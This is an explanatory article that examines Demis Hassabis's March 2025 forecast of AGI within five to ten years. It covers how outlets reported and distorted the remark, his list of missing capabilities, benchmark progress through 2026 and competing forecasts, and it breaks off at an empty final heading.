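# Demis Hassabis's March 2025 forecast of AGI in five to ten years

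## What Hassabis said in London on 17 March 2025

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher who co-founded the lab DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. In March 2025 he was chief executive of the lab, by then called Google DeepMind, and had recently shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins. He no longer runs the lab from day to day. In August 2026 he became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), a message to staff.

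On 17 March 2025, at a Google product event, Hassabis said that over the next five to ten years AI would start moving towards artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Many outlets reported this as a prediction that AGI would arrive within that time, which is not quite what he said. Journalists also quoted some of his words differently.

AGI usually means an AI system that matches people at all kinds of tasks, but researchers have long disagreed about what should qualify. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects a range of definitions and tests. Under one of them, human-level AI would imply that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. Another requires a machine to walk into an average American home, find the ingredients and make a cup of coffee. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. Superintelligence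 is a further stage, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every domain. In London, Hassabis distinguished it from AGI and described it as still theoretical.

### The event

Hassabis spoke at a Google Cloud event that had little to do with AGI. Google Cloud (2025), Google's business computing arm, called it "Gemini for the United Kingdom", after Google's main family of AI models, and held it at Google DeepMind's London headquarters. The broadcaster Tina Daheley moderated a panel of four chief executives: Hassabis, Thomas Kurian of Google Cloud, Allison Kirkby of the telecoms group BT and Mark Read of the advertising group WPP. Google Cloud announced that it was adding a speech model, Chirp 3, to its AI platform and offering to keep British customers' data in the country when they used Agentspace, its workplace AI tool. It also offered free training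 courses, and up to £280,000 in computing credits for British AI startups.

Several outlets covered the event without mentioning AGI. Sandle's Reuters report, *UK must have global ambition in AI, DeepMind's Hassabis says* (2025), led with Hassabis's argument that Britain should be at the forefront of AI if it wanted a say in how the world uses it. Capacity Media's *Google DeepMind CEO* (2025), which places the panel in the morning, highlighted his view that people underestimate British talent. In Technology Magazine's *Google Cloud Strengthens UK Commitment with AI Innovations*, he talks mostly about the models that Google DeepMind had released the week before. The forecast seems to have been a passing remark that a reporter with other interests could easily leave out.

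### The "silver bullet" clarification

The trade publication ITPro, which reported from the event, gives the fullest account of how AGI came up. Digitpatrox's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis says AI isn’t a ‘silver bullet’* is a repost of its article. According to ITPro, Hassabis wanted to clarify an earlier comment that AI was overhyped in the near term. He said he had meant the idea of AI as "a 'silver bullet' to everything in the next couple of years". He did not see that happening yet, and thought "something like AGI" was still "quite a few years away".

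It is unclear which earlier comment he meant. ITPro traces it to the AI Action Summit in Paris the month before, but his recorded complaint about exaggeration there was much narrower. Sun and Mackenzie (2025), in *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*, quote him on the claim that the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent under $6 million on its AI system. A podcast from August 2024 is a better match. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis says AI is both overhyped and underhyped* reports that he called current models "hyped too much" on the podcast and said that people still underestimated the long-term potential, especially of AGI. He may well have repeated this in Paris. He may also have been referring to something he had said a few minutes earlier on the London panel, since the quotation names no place.

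According to ITPro, Hassabis first lowered expectations for the next couple of years, then said that people underrate how much AI could change over the next decade. He gave the five-to-ten-year forecast in support of that second, more optimistic point. Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone had asked him for a date, which may be why his wording was so loose. When the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked him outright two months earlier, he said three to five years.

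### Two versions of one sentence

The most widely repeated quotation came from the business broadcaster CNBC. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade* credits CNBC and quotes Hassabis defining AGI by "all the complicated capabilities" of humans. Burleigh (2025), in the Fortune article *Google DeepMind CEO says that humans have just over 5 years*, does not name CNBC but uses the same unusual phrase, so the wording very probably comes from CNBC too. Her version is more complete than The Decoder's and differs from ITPro's at two points.

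| Part of the remark | ITPro, from the event | Burleigh, in Fortune |
|---|---|---|
| Today's systems | "very impressive" | "very passive" |
| Their limits | "there's still a lot of things they can't do" | the same |
| The period | the next five to ten years | the same |
| What happens to the missing capabilities | "a lot of those capabilities will start coming to the fore" | the same |
| Where that leads | "we'll start moving towards" AGI | the same |
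| What AGI can do | "all the cognitive capabilities" of humans | "all the complicated capabilities" of humans |

The grammar alone makes "passive" hard to believe. Hassabis went on, "but there's still a lot of things they can't do", and that "but" makes sense only after a compliment. Passivity is a shortcoming, so the sentence would contrast one fault with another. Burleigh also quotes him making the same point a second time, and there he calls today's systems "very impressive at certain things" before the "but". In favour of "passive", Hassabis did use the word that day. In Computer Weekly's *DeepMind founder warns of compounding AI agent errors*, he says that AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction, are "not just passive question-answering systems". This shows the word was on his mind, but it doesn't explain why he would follow it with "but".

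The evidence for "cognitive" is even stronger. Two months before the event, in an interview for the newsletter Big Technology, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (Kantrowitz, 2025), he described a consistent view of AGI as a system capable of "exhibiting all the cognitive capabilities humans can", which is nearly identical to ITPro's phrase. Computer Weekly's separate report on the London panel also includes "the cognitive capabilities". In January 2026 he told Big Technology that he meant "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". A month later in New Delhi, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he said that his definition had never changed and again put it in terms of cognitive abilities.

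A third discrepancy suggests which report is more reliable. Hassabis warned that small errors compound when an AI system plans many steps ahead, and gave the example of a one per cent error rate. In ITPro's version the plan runs to 50 or 100 steps, by which time the outcome is "potentially 50/50". In Computer Weekly's it runs to 5,000 steps. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the chance of getting through 50 without an error is about 61 per cent, and through 100 about 37 per cent, so 50/50 falls in between. Over 5,000 steps the chance is practically zero. Only ITPro's number fits his point, which is a reason to trust its transcription and to rely a little less on Computer Weekly as the second source for the word "cognitive".

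ITPro's wording is the better one to quote. It is much more likely to be accurate, although no recording of the panel seems to be public to confirm it. "Impressive" and "passive" sound alike, and "cognitive" and "complicated" start alike, so a poor recording or inaccurate transcription software could have caused both errors, but this is a guess.

### Why "cognitive" matters

If AGI must have all the complicated capabilities of humans, including plumbing, surgery and tennis, it needs a very good robot body. A system without a body might qualify if the definition covers only cognitive capabilities.

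Some researchers draw this line between cognitive and physical ability. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) leaves out motor skills and the sense of touch because it is meant to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Google DeepMind's own *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) starts from a taxonomy of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match. Working out where a stranger keeps the coffee is a cognitive problem, but pouring it without spilling is largely motor control, so only part of the coffee test is relevant by this standard.

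According to Stellar Moments' summary of the January 2026 interview, Hassabis extended AGI to physical intelligence, giving elite sport, control of the body and robotics as examples. It is therefore unclear whether the word "cognitive" excludes physical skill. If AI software matched people years before robots did, readers could disagree about whether the forecast had been fulfilled.

The word "all", which is in both versions, probably raises the bar more than either adjective. *A Definition of AGI* requires what well-educated individuals can often do, and expressly not everyone's combined knowledge and skills. Hassabis set a much higher standard, telling Kantrowitz that an AGI should be robust across all cognitive tasks and able to invent scientific hypotheses as well as prove existing ones. He asked whether a system could invent the game of Go, which today's systems only play, or could have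 come up with relativity from the information Einstein had. By January 2026, according to Stellar Moments' summary, he was adding Picasso and Mozart to the list. No human has had the abilities of both Einstein and Mozart, so a system that met this standard would outdo any single person, and some people would already be calling it superintelligence.

### What the sentence commits him to

Even in ITPro's wording, Hassabis committed himself to little. He said that "a lot of" the missing capabilities, not necessarily all of them, would "start coming to the fore", and that AI would "start moving towards" AGI. Taken literally, all of that could come true by 2035 with AGI still a long way off.

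He probably did not mean it so literally. In January he had told Kantrowitz that "we're getting closer and closer" to AGI, and it would be odd for him to predict the start of a movement he thought was well under way. Computer Weekly paraphrased him as saying that AI would have evolved into AGI within ten years, and quoted him on "a moment when we have finally arrived with a kind of general intelligence", but only the paraphrase connects that moment to the ten years. Hassabis most likely did expect AGI at around that time, and would have said so if pressed. Still, what he said on the record is weaker than "AGI will be here in five to ten years", and attributing the stronger claim to him relies on an inference about what he meant.

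The forecast's dates are also somewhat ambiguous. The natural reading counts five to ten years from the day of the event, which gives a window from 17 March 2030 to 17 March 2035. But Hassabis said "over" the next five to ten years, which could also mean a period that begins at once and ends somewhere in that window. If AGI arrived in 2028, it would be too early for the first reading but would fit the second.

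Hassabis attached no probability to any of this. He could have said the same thing whether he was almost sure of AGI by 2035 or thought it slightly more likely than not, and nothing he said in London shows which he believed. If AGI came in 2037, that would be a bad miss for a near-certain forecast but unremarkable for one made at slightly better than even odds.

He also named no test for whether AGI had arrived. The reports of his London remark don't mention the questions about Go and relativity from January, which were at least the beginnings of one. Nor do they mention the Levels of AGI framework, a series of stages on the way to general intelligence that Google DeepMind had presented in 2023. However, there was no agreed measure he could have cited. A year after the event, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* still said it was difficult to judge how close AGI was because of "a lack of clarity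 about how general intelligence should be operationalized and measured".

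## The capabilities he said were missing

Hassabis was more specific in London about what stood in the way of AGI. DeepMind had built systems that could plan and pursue goals in games such as Go, and those abilities now had to work outside games. In remarks that The Decoder took from CNBC, he asked "how fast can we generalize the planning ideas" to the real world, "on top of things like world models". A world model simulates how an environment behaves, so that a system can predict the results of its actions. Planning means choosing a sequence of actions by predicting their results, so it depends on how accurate those predictions are.

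### Why games are easier

AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had several advantages that a system acting in the real world lacks. Go has exact rules, so a program can predict exactly what the board will look like after any move. It can try thousands of continuations in a perfect simulation before it chooses one, and the bad ones have no consequences. Both players see the whole board. Each game also ends in a clear result, which shows whether a plan worked and which the program can learn from. Go is hard because there are far too many possible games to search. AlphaGo used neural networks to pick out promising moves and concentrated its search on those.

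Hassabis contrasted this with the real world, where, as Computer Weekly quotes him, "there's hidden information that we don't know about". In a 2026 conversation at Stanford (McDowell, 2026), he added that games let a system practise safely many times. Even with these advantages, DeepMind's early Atari system, which learned only from the 20,000 or so pixels on the screen, went months without winning a point at Pong.

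A summary of Hassabis's views by the software company Epsilla (2026) lists three conditions under which AI can succeed at a scientific problem as AlphaGo did at Go: a huge number of combinations to search, a clear objective, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator. Protein folding met all three, though there was barely enough data. Biologists had worked out about 150,000 structures, out of some 200 million known proteins.

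Most human plans don't meet these conditions. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Hassabis gives the example of someone who spends four years on a degree to get a better job in ten years. The job market has no fixed rules, nobody can replay the four years, and what counts as a better job is partly up to the student.

### How a one per cent error compounds

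Hassabis argued that even an almost perfect world model would not be enough, because small errors compound over many steps. His example was a one per cent error rate, which Digitpatrox quotes him comparing to compound interest. If each step goes wrong with probability *e*, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting through *n* steps without an error is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 50 per cent after roughly 0.693/*e* steps, so a system's error rate has to fall to a tenth for it to plan ten times as far.

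| Error rate per step | Steps until the chance of no error falls to 90% | Steps until it falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10 | about 69 |
| 0.1% | about 105 | about 693 |
| 0.01% | about 1,050 | about 6,930 |

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a single one ruins the plan, but neither assumption is quite realistic. Errors often share a cause. A model that has learned the wrong rule for locks, for example, will get every locked door wrong but may do fine everywhere else. For a given average error rate, errors that cluster like this make flawless runs more common.

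The assumption that mistakes cannot be repaired matters more. If an agent notices and fixes 90 per cent of its mistakes before they do harm, its effective error rate drops from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and its chance of success falls to half after 693 steps rather than 69. If it fixes 99 per cent, it has a 61 per cent chance of completing even the 5,000 steps in Computer Weekly's version of the example.

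However, Hassabis was talking about errors in the world model, which are harder to catch. A system that is still planning can check its steps only against its own simulation, so it can't tell whether the simulation is wrong. To find out, it has to act, look at what happened and plan again. This works well if feedback is quick and mistakes are reversible. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again with almost nothing lost, but a student who picked the wrong degree may not find out for years. The calculation is therefore too pessimistic for agents that write software, and more accurate for plans whose results come late.

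### How his list changed

Two months before the London event, Hassabis had given Kantrowitz a longer list of missing capabilities: reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory. Hierarchical planning means dividing a goal into smaller ones and planning each separately, as people do when they choose a university long before they look up the bus to it. Hassabis also complained that systems were very strong at some things and "surprisingly weak and flawed" at others. He said they couldn't invent hypotheses, which was the point of his questions about Go and relativity.

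By September 2025 he had added continual learning, the ability to gain lasting knowledge and skills after training has ended. A language model can look up a fact and use it for the rest of a conversation, but the model itself doesn't change. Windows Central's *Google DeepMind CEO dismisses claims of PhD-level AI as "nonsense"* reports that he raised continual learning at a conference, where he also returned to inconsistency and dismissed rivals' talk of "PhD intelligences" because the systems reached that level only on some tasks.

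In January 2026 Hassabis told Kantrowitz that what was missing was continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of the context window (the material a model can consider at one time) and "better long-term reasoning and planning". The list no longer included reasoning in general, only reasoning over long periods. That seems to fairly reflect what had improved in the meantime.

In December 2025, according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks*, Hassabis guessed that AGI would need "one or two more big breakthroughs" in addition to scaling, which means improving models with more computing power, data and parameters. He meant advances on the level of AlphaGo or the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. A month later he said that scaling might be enough, but that if pushed he would bet against it. Either way, he was sure that large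 models would be a key component of AGI, unlike critics who consider them a dead end.

The best argument for his view is continual learning. More computing power lets a model learn more during training, but it isn't obvious why it would make the model keep learning afterwards. Hassabis has some reason to think the problem can be solved, since AlphaGo's successors improved on what they already knew by playing. He conceded that games are "a lot easier than the messy real world" and that the technique might not carry over.

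His own experience gives some reason for doubt. At Stanford he told McDowell's audience that probably the only scientific surprise of the past fifteen years had been how well transformers learned language from the internet without acting in the world through robots or simulations, which he had expected to be necessary. World models or continual learning could also turn out to be unnecessary. The prediction is also hard to check, because many small improvements to memory could close that gap without an identifiable breakthrough.

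### Planning, reasoning and consistency in late 2026

Planning has improved greatly where a computer can check the result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, METR paid people to do the tasks, averaged the times of those who succeeded, and gave the same tasks to the models. In the original measurements, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 50 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months.

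*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, that length grew almost fiftyfold in the twenty months after the London event.

The latest figures are less exact than the early ones. In January 2026 METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026), but models soon outgrew the new set too. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored "at least 16 hours", with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. METR's November update added longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving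 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for most jobs. If the risk of failure were constant each hour, as in the compounding formula, a model with a 40-hour horizon would be 90 per cent reliable only on tasks of up to six hours, and 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes. Real failures may not follow the formula, but a week-long horizon doesn't mean that a model can reliably finish a week's work.

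METR also gave models tasks that call for judgment, and they did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits Hassabis's argument about games rather well, because a programming task with automatic tests has a score and allows endless retries, much like Go, while designing a useful evaluation has neither advantage.

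The gap has probably narrowed the most in reasoning, the first item on his January 2025 list. Researchers at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers that physics benchmarks had marked as wrong, and found that only 12 were real physics errors by the model. The rest came from problems such as ambiguous questions and incorrect reference answers. After the researchers fixed the tests, scores that had been as low as 30 per cent rose to as high as 94 per cent, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). These questions have known answers, though, so the result doesn't show whether a model can find a question worth asking.

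Consistency has improved a lot from a very low start. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent managed 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, which still fell short on most of the projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

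### World models and continual learning

Progress on world models is harder to judge. Google DeepMind's Veo generates video, and Hassabis told Kantrowitz that 10 or 20 seconds of a realistic scene already amount to "sort of a model of the physical world". The company's Genie systems go further and generate worlds that respond to a user's actions. In a 2026 interview that Versolexis transcribed, he said such a system would have amazed him five or ten years earlier.

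Hassabis said that the physics in Veo's scenes was accurate enough to satisfy the human eye but not completely accurate. A planner needs the physics to be right, not only to look right. His argument about compounding errors also depends on the error rate per step, which realistic footage doesn't measure.

An experiment by the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues shows how large the difference can be. They gave a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, hoping it would recover the law of gravity. According to Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, the model produced a different, wrong law for each system. It was a specialised model of orbits, so the result is weak evidence of how good Genie is. But it shows that a system can learn something useful about its training examples without finding the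 rule behind them, and such a system may well fail when a plan involves situations unlike those examples.

Continual learning seems to have progressed least. In January 2026 Hassabis said that nobody had solved it. Google had just released Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets its assistant draw on a user's own data, and he called this "the first baby steps". He wanted a method that changes the model itself over time, which putting more data into the context window doesn't do. At Stanford a few months later, he still said AGI needed "extra things" that the leading labs were working on.

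How much this matters depends on the job. An agent can keep notes and reread them, which may be enough for a week-long project. It is less likely to be enough for work that people get better at over months of practice, because much of what they learn is hard to write down.

### Whether the mathematics counts as invention

Hassabis set his standard for invention before the most impressive results appeared. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz that current AI systems were "nowhere near" the creativity of great scientists and artists, however many Erdős problems they solved. Paul Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of open questions. In May an AI system disproved one of his best-known conjectures, which had stood for 80 years. In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

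These results meet part of his standard. He had asked for systems that could come up with their own conjectures as well as prove existing ones, and it is now hard to dispute that AI can do the second. But Erdős posed his problem in 1946 and Bernhard Riemann posed his in 1859, so a person had already decided what was worth proving. According to Epsilla, Hassabis has an even stricter test, in which an AI should come up with new problems that leading mathematicians think are worth a lifetime of study. The problems should be on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, so AI has solved a problem of that quality but has not shown that it can pose one.

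The line between solving and inventing isn't sharp, since a hard proof can require new concepts. Zhang reports that Mullainathan called the May result a real conceptual advance because the system introduced some small new abstractions rather than relying on brute force. Mullainathan also said that it combined ideas already in the literature and made no leap like Einstein's. At Stanford, Hassabis said that AlphaGo had found new strategies in a game people had played for over 2,000 years, and that there were higher levels of creativity. The 2026 mathematics is more novel than AlphaGo's moves but less novel than a new theory of physics.

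### The Einstein test

In New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis proposed an experiment based on his question about relativity. He suggested training a model only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that he was still proposing the experiment that October.

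Zahavy (2026), one of Hassabis's own researchers, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models can't come up with new theories as Einstein did. He distinguishes three kinds of inference. Induction finds a general rule in many examples, deduction works out what follows from a rule, and abduction proposes a new explanation for something puzzling. Zahavy argues that Einstein had too little data for induction and couldn't have deduced his axioms, because deduction starts from axioms. Einstein therefore needed abduction, for which Zahavy thinks language models have no mechanism. Zahavy proposes the same remedy that Hassabis does for planning, a physically consistent world model.

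The argument makes a good case that compressing data wouldn't have been enough to produce general relativity. It is less convincing as proof that language models are "structurally incapable" of the leap. A model can generate explanations that nobody has given before, but it is an open question whether it can generate good ones and recognise them.

The first attempts at something like the test have mostly failed. Zhang, summarising a report in Nature, describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that an independent researcher trained on texts from before 1900. When it was given the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, one of its outputs suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. Usually it only imitated the language of its sources. Another team trained a model on texts from before 1930 and found that it could sometimes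 answer questions about the 1950s, because wrongly dated documents had slipped into the training data.

These failures are weak evidence about the best current systems. Far less text survives from before 1900 than is now on the internet, and a model trained on so little would probably be poor at physics whether or not it could make conceptual leaps. A success would also need careful interpretation, because the training data would contain some of Einstein's boldest steps. By 1911 he had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. A fair trial would need historical data with no later material mixed in and a way to make a model highly capable without teaching it later physics, and it isn't clear that enough old text exists for that.

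## How the forecast was received, and who expected AGI sooner or later

Most people who read about the forecast got it second-hand, and it tended to become more definite in the retelling.

Reporters looking for British news left out the forecast. Sandle and Silicon UK's *DeepMind's Hassabis Urges UK To Expand AI Ambitions* covered Britain's place in AI and Hassabis's call for international standards on the use of copyrighted material in building AI models. This was reasonable, since copyright holders were already suing AI companies and no decision about AGI was due that week.

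Fortune said in its headline that humans have "just over 5 years" before AI outsmarts them. This drops the later half of Hassabis's range of five to ten years. It also presents the start of a movement towards AGI as a deadline, and a system that matches people as one that surpasses them. Burleigh's article focuses on jobs, although she quotes nothing from Hassabis about work. Her examples include the payments company Klarna, which had shrunk from 4,500 staff to about 3,500 by not replacing people who left. Klarna did this with the AI of the time, so its example is little help in predicting when AGI will arrive.

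The Decoder stayed closer to what he said, with a headline about the "first AGI systems within decade", but it too had AGI arriving in that period, when Hassabis had spoken only of moving towards it. It placed him among the cautious, alongside Yann LeCun, then Meta's leading AI researcher. Fortune had made the same remark sound alarming, but Burleigh was writing there for office workers, to whom five years sounds soon. The Decoder presented it as sober to readers who had been hearing forecasts of two or three years from other companies.

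Later reports were even looser. In *Google Deepmind CEO believes artificial general intelligence (AGI) will emerge*, for the gaming site Shacknews, Denzer described the forecast as AI matching people "in every task", perhaps within five years. By 4 April, Nolan (2025) had written in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* that Hassabis thought AGI would "likely" arrive in five to ten years. Nolan credited NBC News, presumably a slip for CNBC. The word "likely" was new, since Hassabis had given no probability in London.

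### Other forecasts in early 2025

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, expected AI to surpass people "in almost everything" within two to three years. According to Nolan, he increasingly found the term AGI problematic. Sam Altman of OpenAI gave no date, but wrote that his company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Elon Musk had given the earliest date. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from AI Forecast Ledger, a website that scores public predictions, lists his forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

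Robin Li, who runs the Chinese technology company Baidu, thought AGI was more than ten years away. Burleigh quotes him saying in 2024 that AGI was "still quite a few years away". Hassabis used almost exactly the same phrase in London, though his forecast was five to ten years. Li's estimate starts in 2034, so it overlaps with the end of Hassabis's window.

LeCun doubted the method, which makes it hard to tell when he expected AGI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed AGI predictions as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and wanted AI development to focus on economic benefits, according to The Decoder.

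The Decoder also cited a survey in which, it said, most researchers didn't believe that large language models could achieve AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published the survey the same month, in a report on the future of AI research. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 24 researchers prepared the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and 475 people took part in the survey. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* says that 67 per cent of them were academics and 19 per cent worked for companies. The survey asked whether "scaling up" current AI approaches could lead to AGI, as Landymore describes the question in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, and 76 per cent thought this "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

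The survey question covers every current approach, not only language models, and doesn't mention a date, so someone who expected a decisive breakthrough in 2028 and AGI in 2030 could have answered "very unlikely". Hassabis himself leaned towards the majority view, since he later said that, if pushed, he would bet against scaling alone. The survey is decent evidence that researchers thought AGI would need new ideas, but not that his forecast of five to ten years was wrong.

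Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median of 2030, according to The Decoder. Benjamin Todd reviewed such forecasts for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, and found a weakness in every group of experts. Company leaders know most about the next systems but have reasons to exaggerate. Published researchers understand the technology but contradict themselves. Todd's *Shrinking AGI timelines* cites a 2023 survey in which researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could do every task better or more cheaply than people by 2047, but only a 20 per cent chance that it could automate every occupation by 2079, although an occupation is just a set of tasks. Todd concluded that expert opinion doesn't settle whether AGI will arrive before 2030.

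Two weeks after the London event, Hassabis's lab published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, in which Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) said they were "highly uncertain" about when powerful AI would arrive but found it "plausible" by 2030. They needed this assumption for planning, because if AGI might come that soon, a lab should prefer safety methods that it can quickly add to the way it already trains models. Nolan's headline presented this assumption as a prediction, much as other headlines had done with Hassabis's remark. Shane Legg, who had founded DeepMind with Hassabis and whose median forecast for AGI had long been 2028, was a co-author of the paper. Nolan also mentions a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander, in which AI surpasses human intelligence in 2027.

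| Forecaster | What they expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | AI smarter than any human | by the end of 2025 |
| Amodei | AI better than people "in almost everything" | 2027 to 2028 |
| Kokotajlo and Alexander | AI that surpasses human intelligence | 2027 |
| Legg | AGI | 2028 (median) |
| Metaculus users | AGI by a four-part test that includes robotics | 2030 (median) |
| Google DeepMind's safety paper | AI at the level of the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks | "plausible" by 2030 |
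| Hassabis | a start towards AI with all human cognitive capabilities | 2030 to 2035 |
| Li | AGI | after 2034 |

### How high the bar is

These dates differ partly because people were predicting different things. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet that standard years before it could come up with relativity, as Hassabis requires. The safety paper's standard is demanding, but it is also well below Hassabis's, so he could have agreed with the whole paper and still expected AGI, in his sense, in 2033.

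Todd thinks the Metaculus test is too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind, and too lax because it leaves out long projects and new scientific insights. By February 2026 the median forecast had moved back to 2033, even though models were improving quickly. Slow progress in robotics may be part of the reason.

Hassabis and Amodei disagreed about the pace of progress as well as the bar for AGI. In January 2026 they appeared together at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, Amodei told an audience there that AI would reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years. That is not far below Hassabis's bar for AGI, but Hassabis gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI within the decade.

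### Whether AGI needs new breakthroughs

At Davos, Hassabis repeated that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs. LeCun, who had left Meta to found a company developing world models, said language models would never reach AGI. Like Hassabis, he linked planning to world models, and he couldn't imagine anyone building agents without such foresight.

People have since built quite capable agents on top of language models, so either agents need less foresight than LeCun thought or the models have acquired some. There is some evidence that they have. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can explore an unfamiliar environment without instructions and work out how the environment behaves and what the goal is. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7 per cent in the standard setup and 99.9 per cent with an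 adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. It also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels.

That is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can't learn how a new environment works. But these are self-contained puzzles with exact rules, which makes them more like Go than like working in a kitchen. LeCun's examples at Davos were domestic robots and fully self-driving cars, and a high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that language models could run either.

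Whether AGI requires new breakthroughs also affects the forecast date less than one might think. Hassabis thought breakthroughs were necessary but still expected AGI within about ten years, because he expected researchers to make them. How soon they do may depend on how much AI helps with the research.

### Whether AI speeds up AI research

Amodei also predicted at Davos that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. This is relevant to AGI because much of an AI lab's research consists of writing software and running experiments. If models took over that work, each generation would help build the next one sooner. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Amodei was arguing that AI increasingly built its own successors, and was calling on the industry to slow down.

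Hassabis may have expected a slower pace because faster programming might not help much with inventing conjectures, one of the gaps he listed. Shah and colleagues at his lab nevertheless found it plausible that automated research would lead to more and better AI systems, which would automate still more research, in a "runaway positive feedback loop". They based this on models of economic growth because there was little direct evidence at the time.

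Better evidence came in November 2026 from the nonprofit METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up.

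The main measure was an index combining many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. This is much better than asking employees how much faster they feel. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because people are bad at judging such things. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it.

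If Hassabis's five to ten years assumed the old pace of progress, and the whole field doubled that pace in October 2025, his window for AGI would run from early 2028 to mid-2030. At 1.4 times the old pace, it would run from the end of 2028 to mid-2032.

That calculation is only a rough illustration, and it double-counts any acceleration Hassabis may already have allowed for. More importantly, METR measured well-specified tasks, the kind he thought AI would master first. Nobody has shown that work on continual learning or on inventing hypotheses has sped up by the same factor. One doubling also doesn't establish a self-reinforcing loop, which would require the speed-up to keep growing. But Amodei's side has the stronger argument on the narrower question of whether AI already speeds up AI research.

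### The rival forecasts in December 2026

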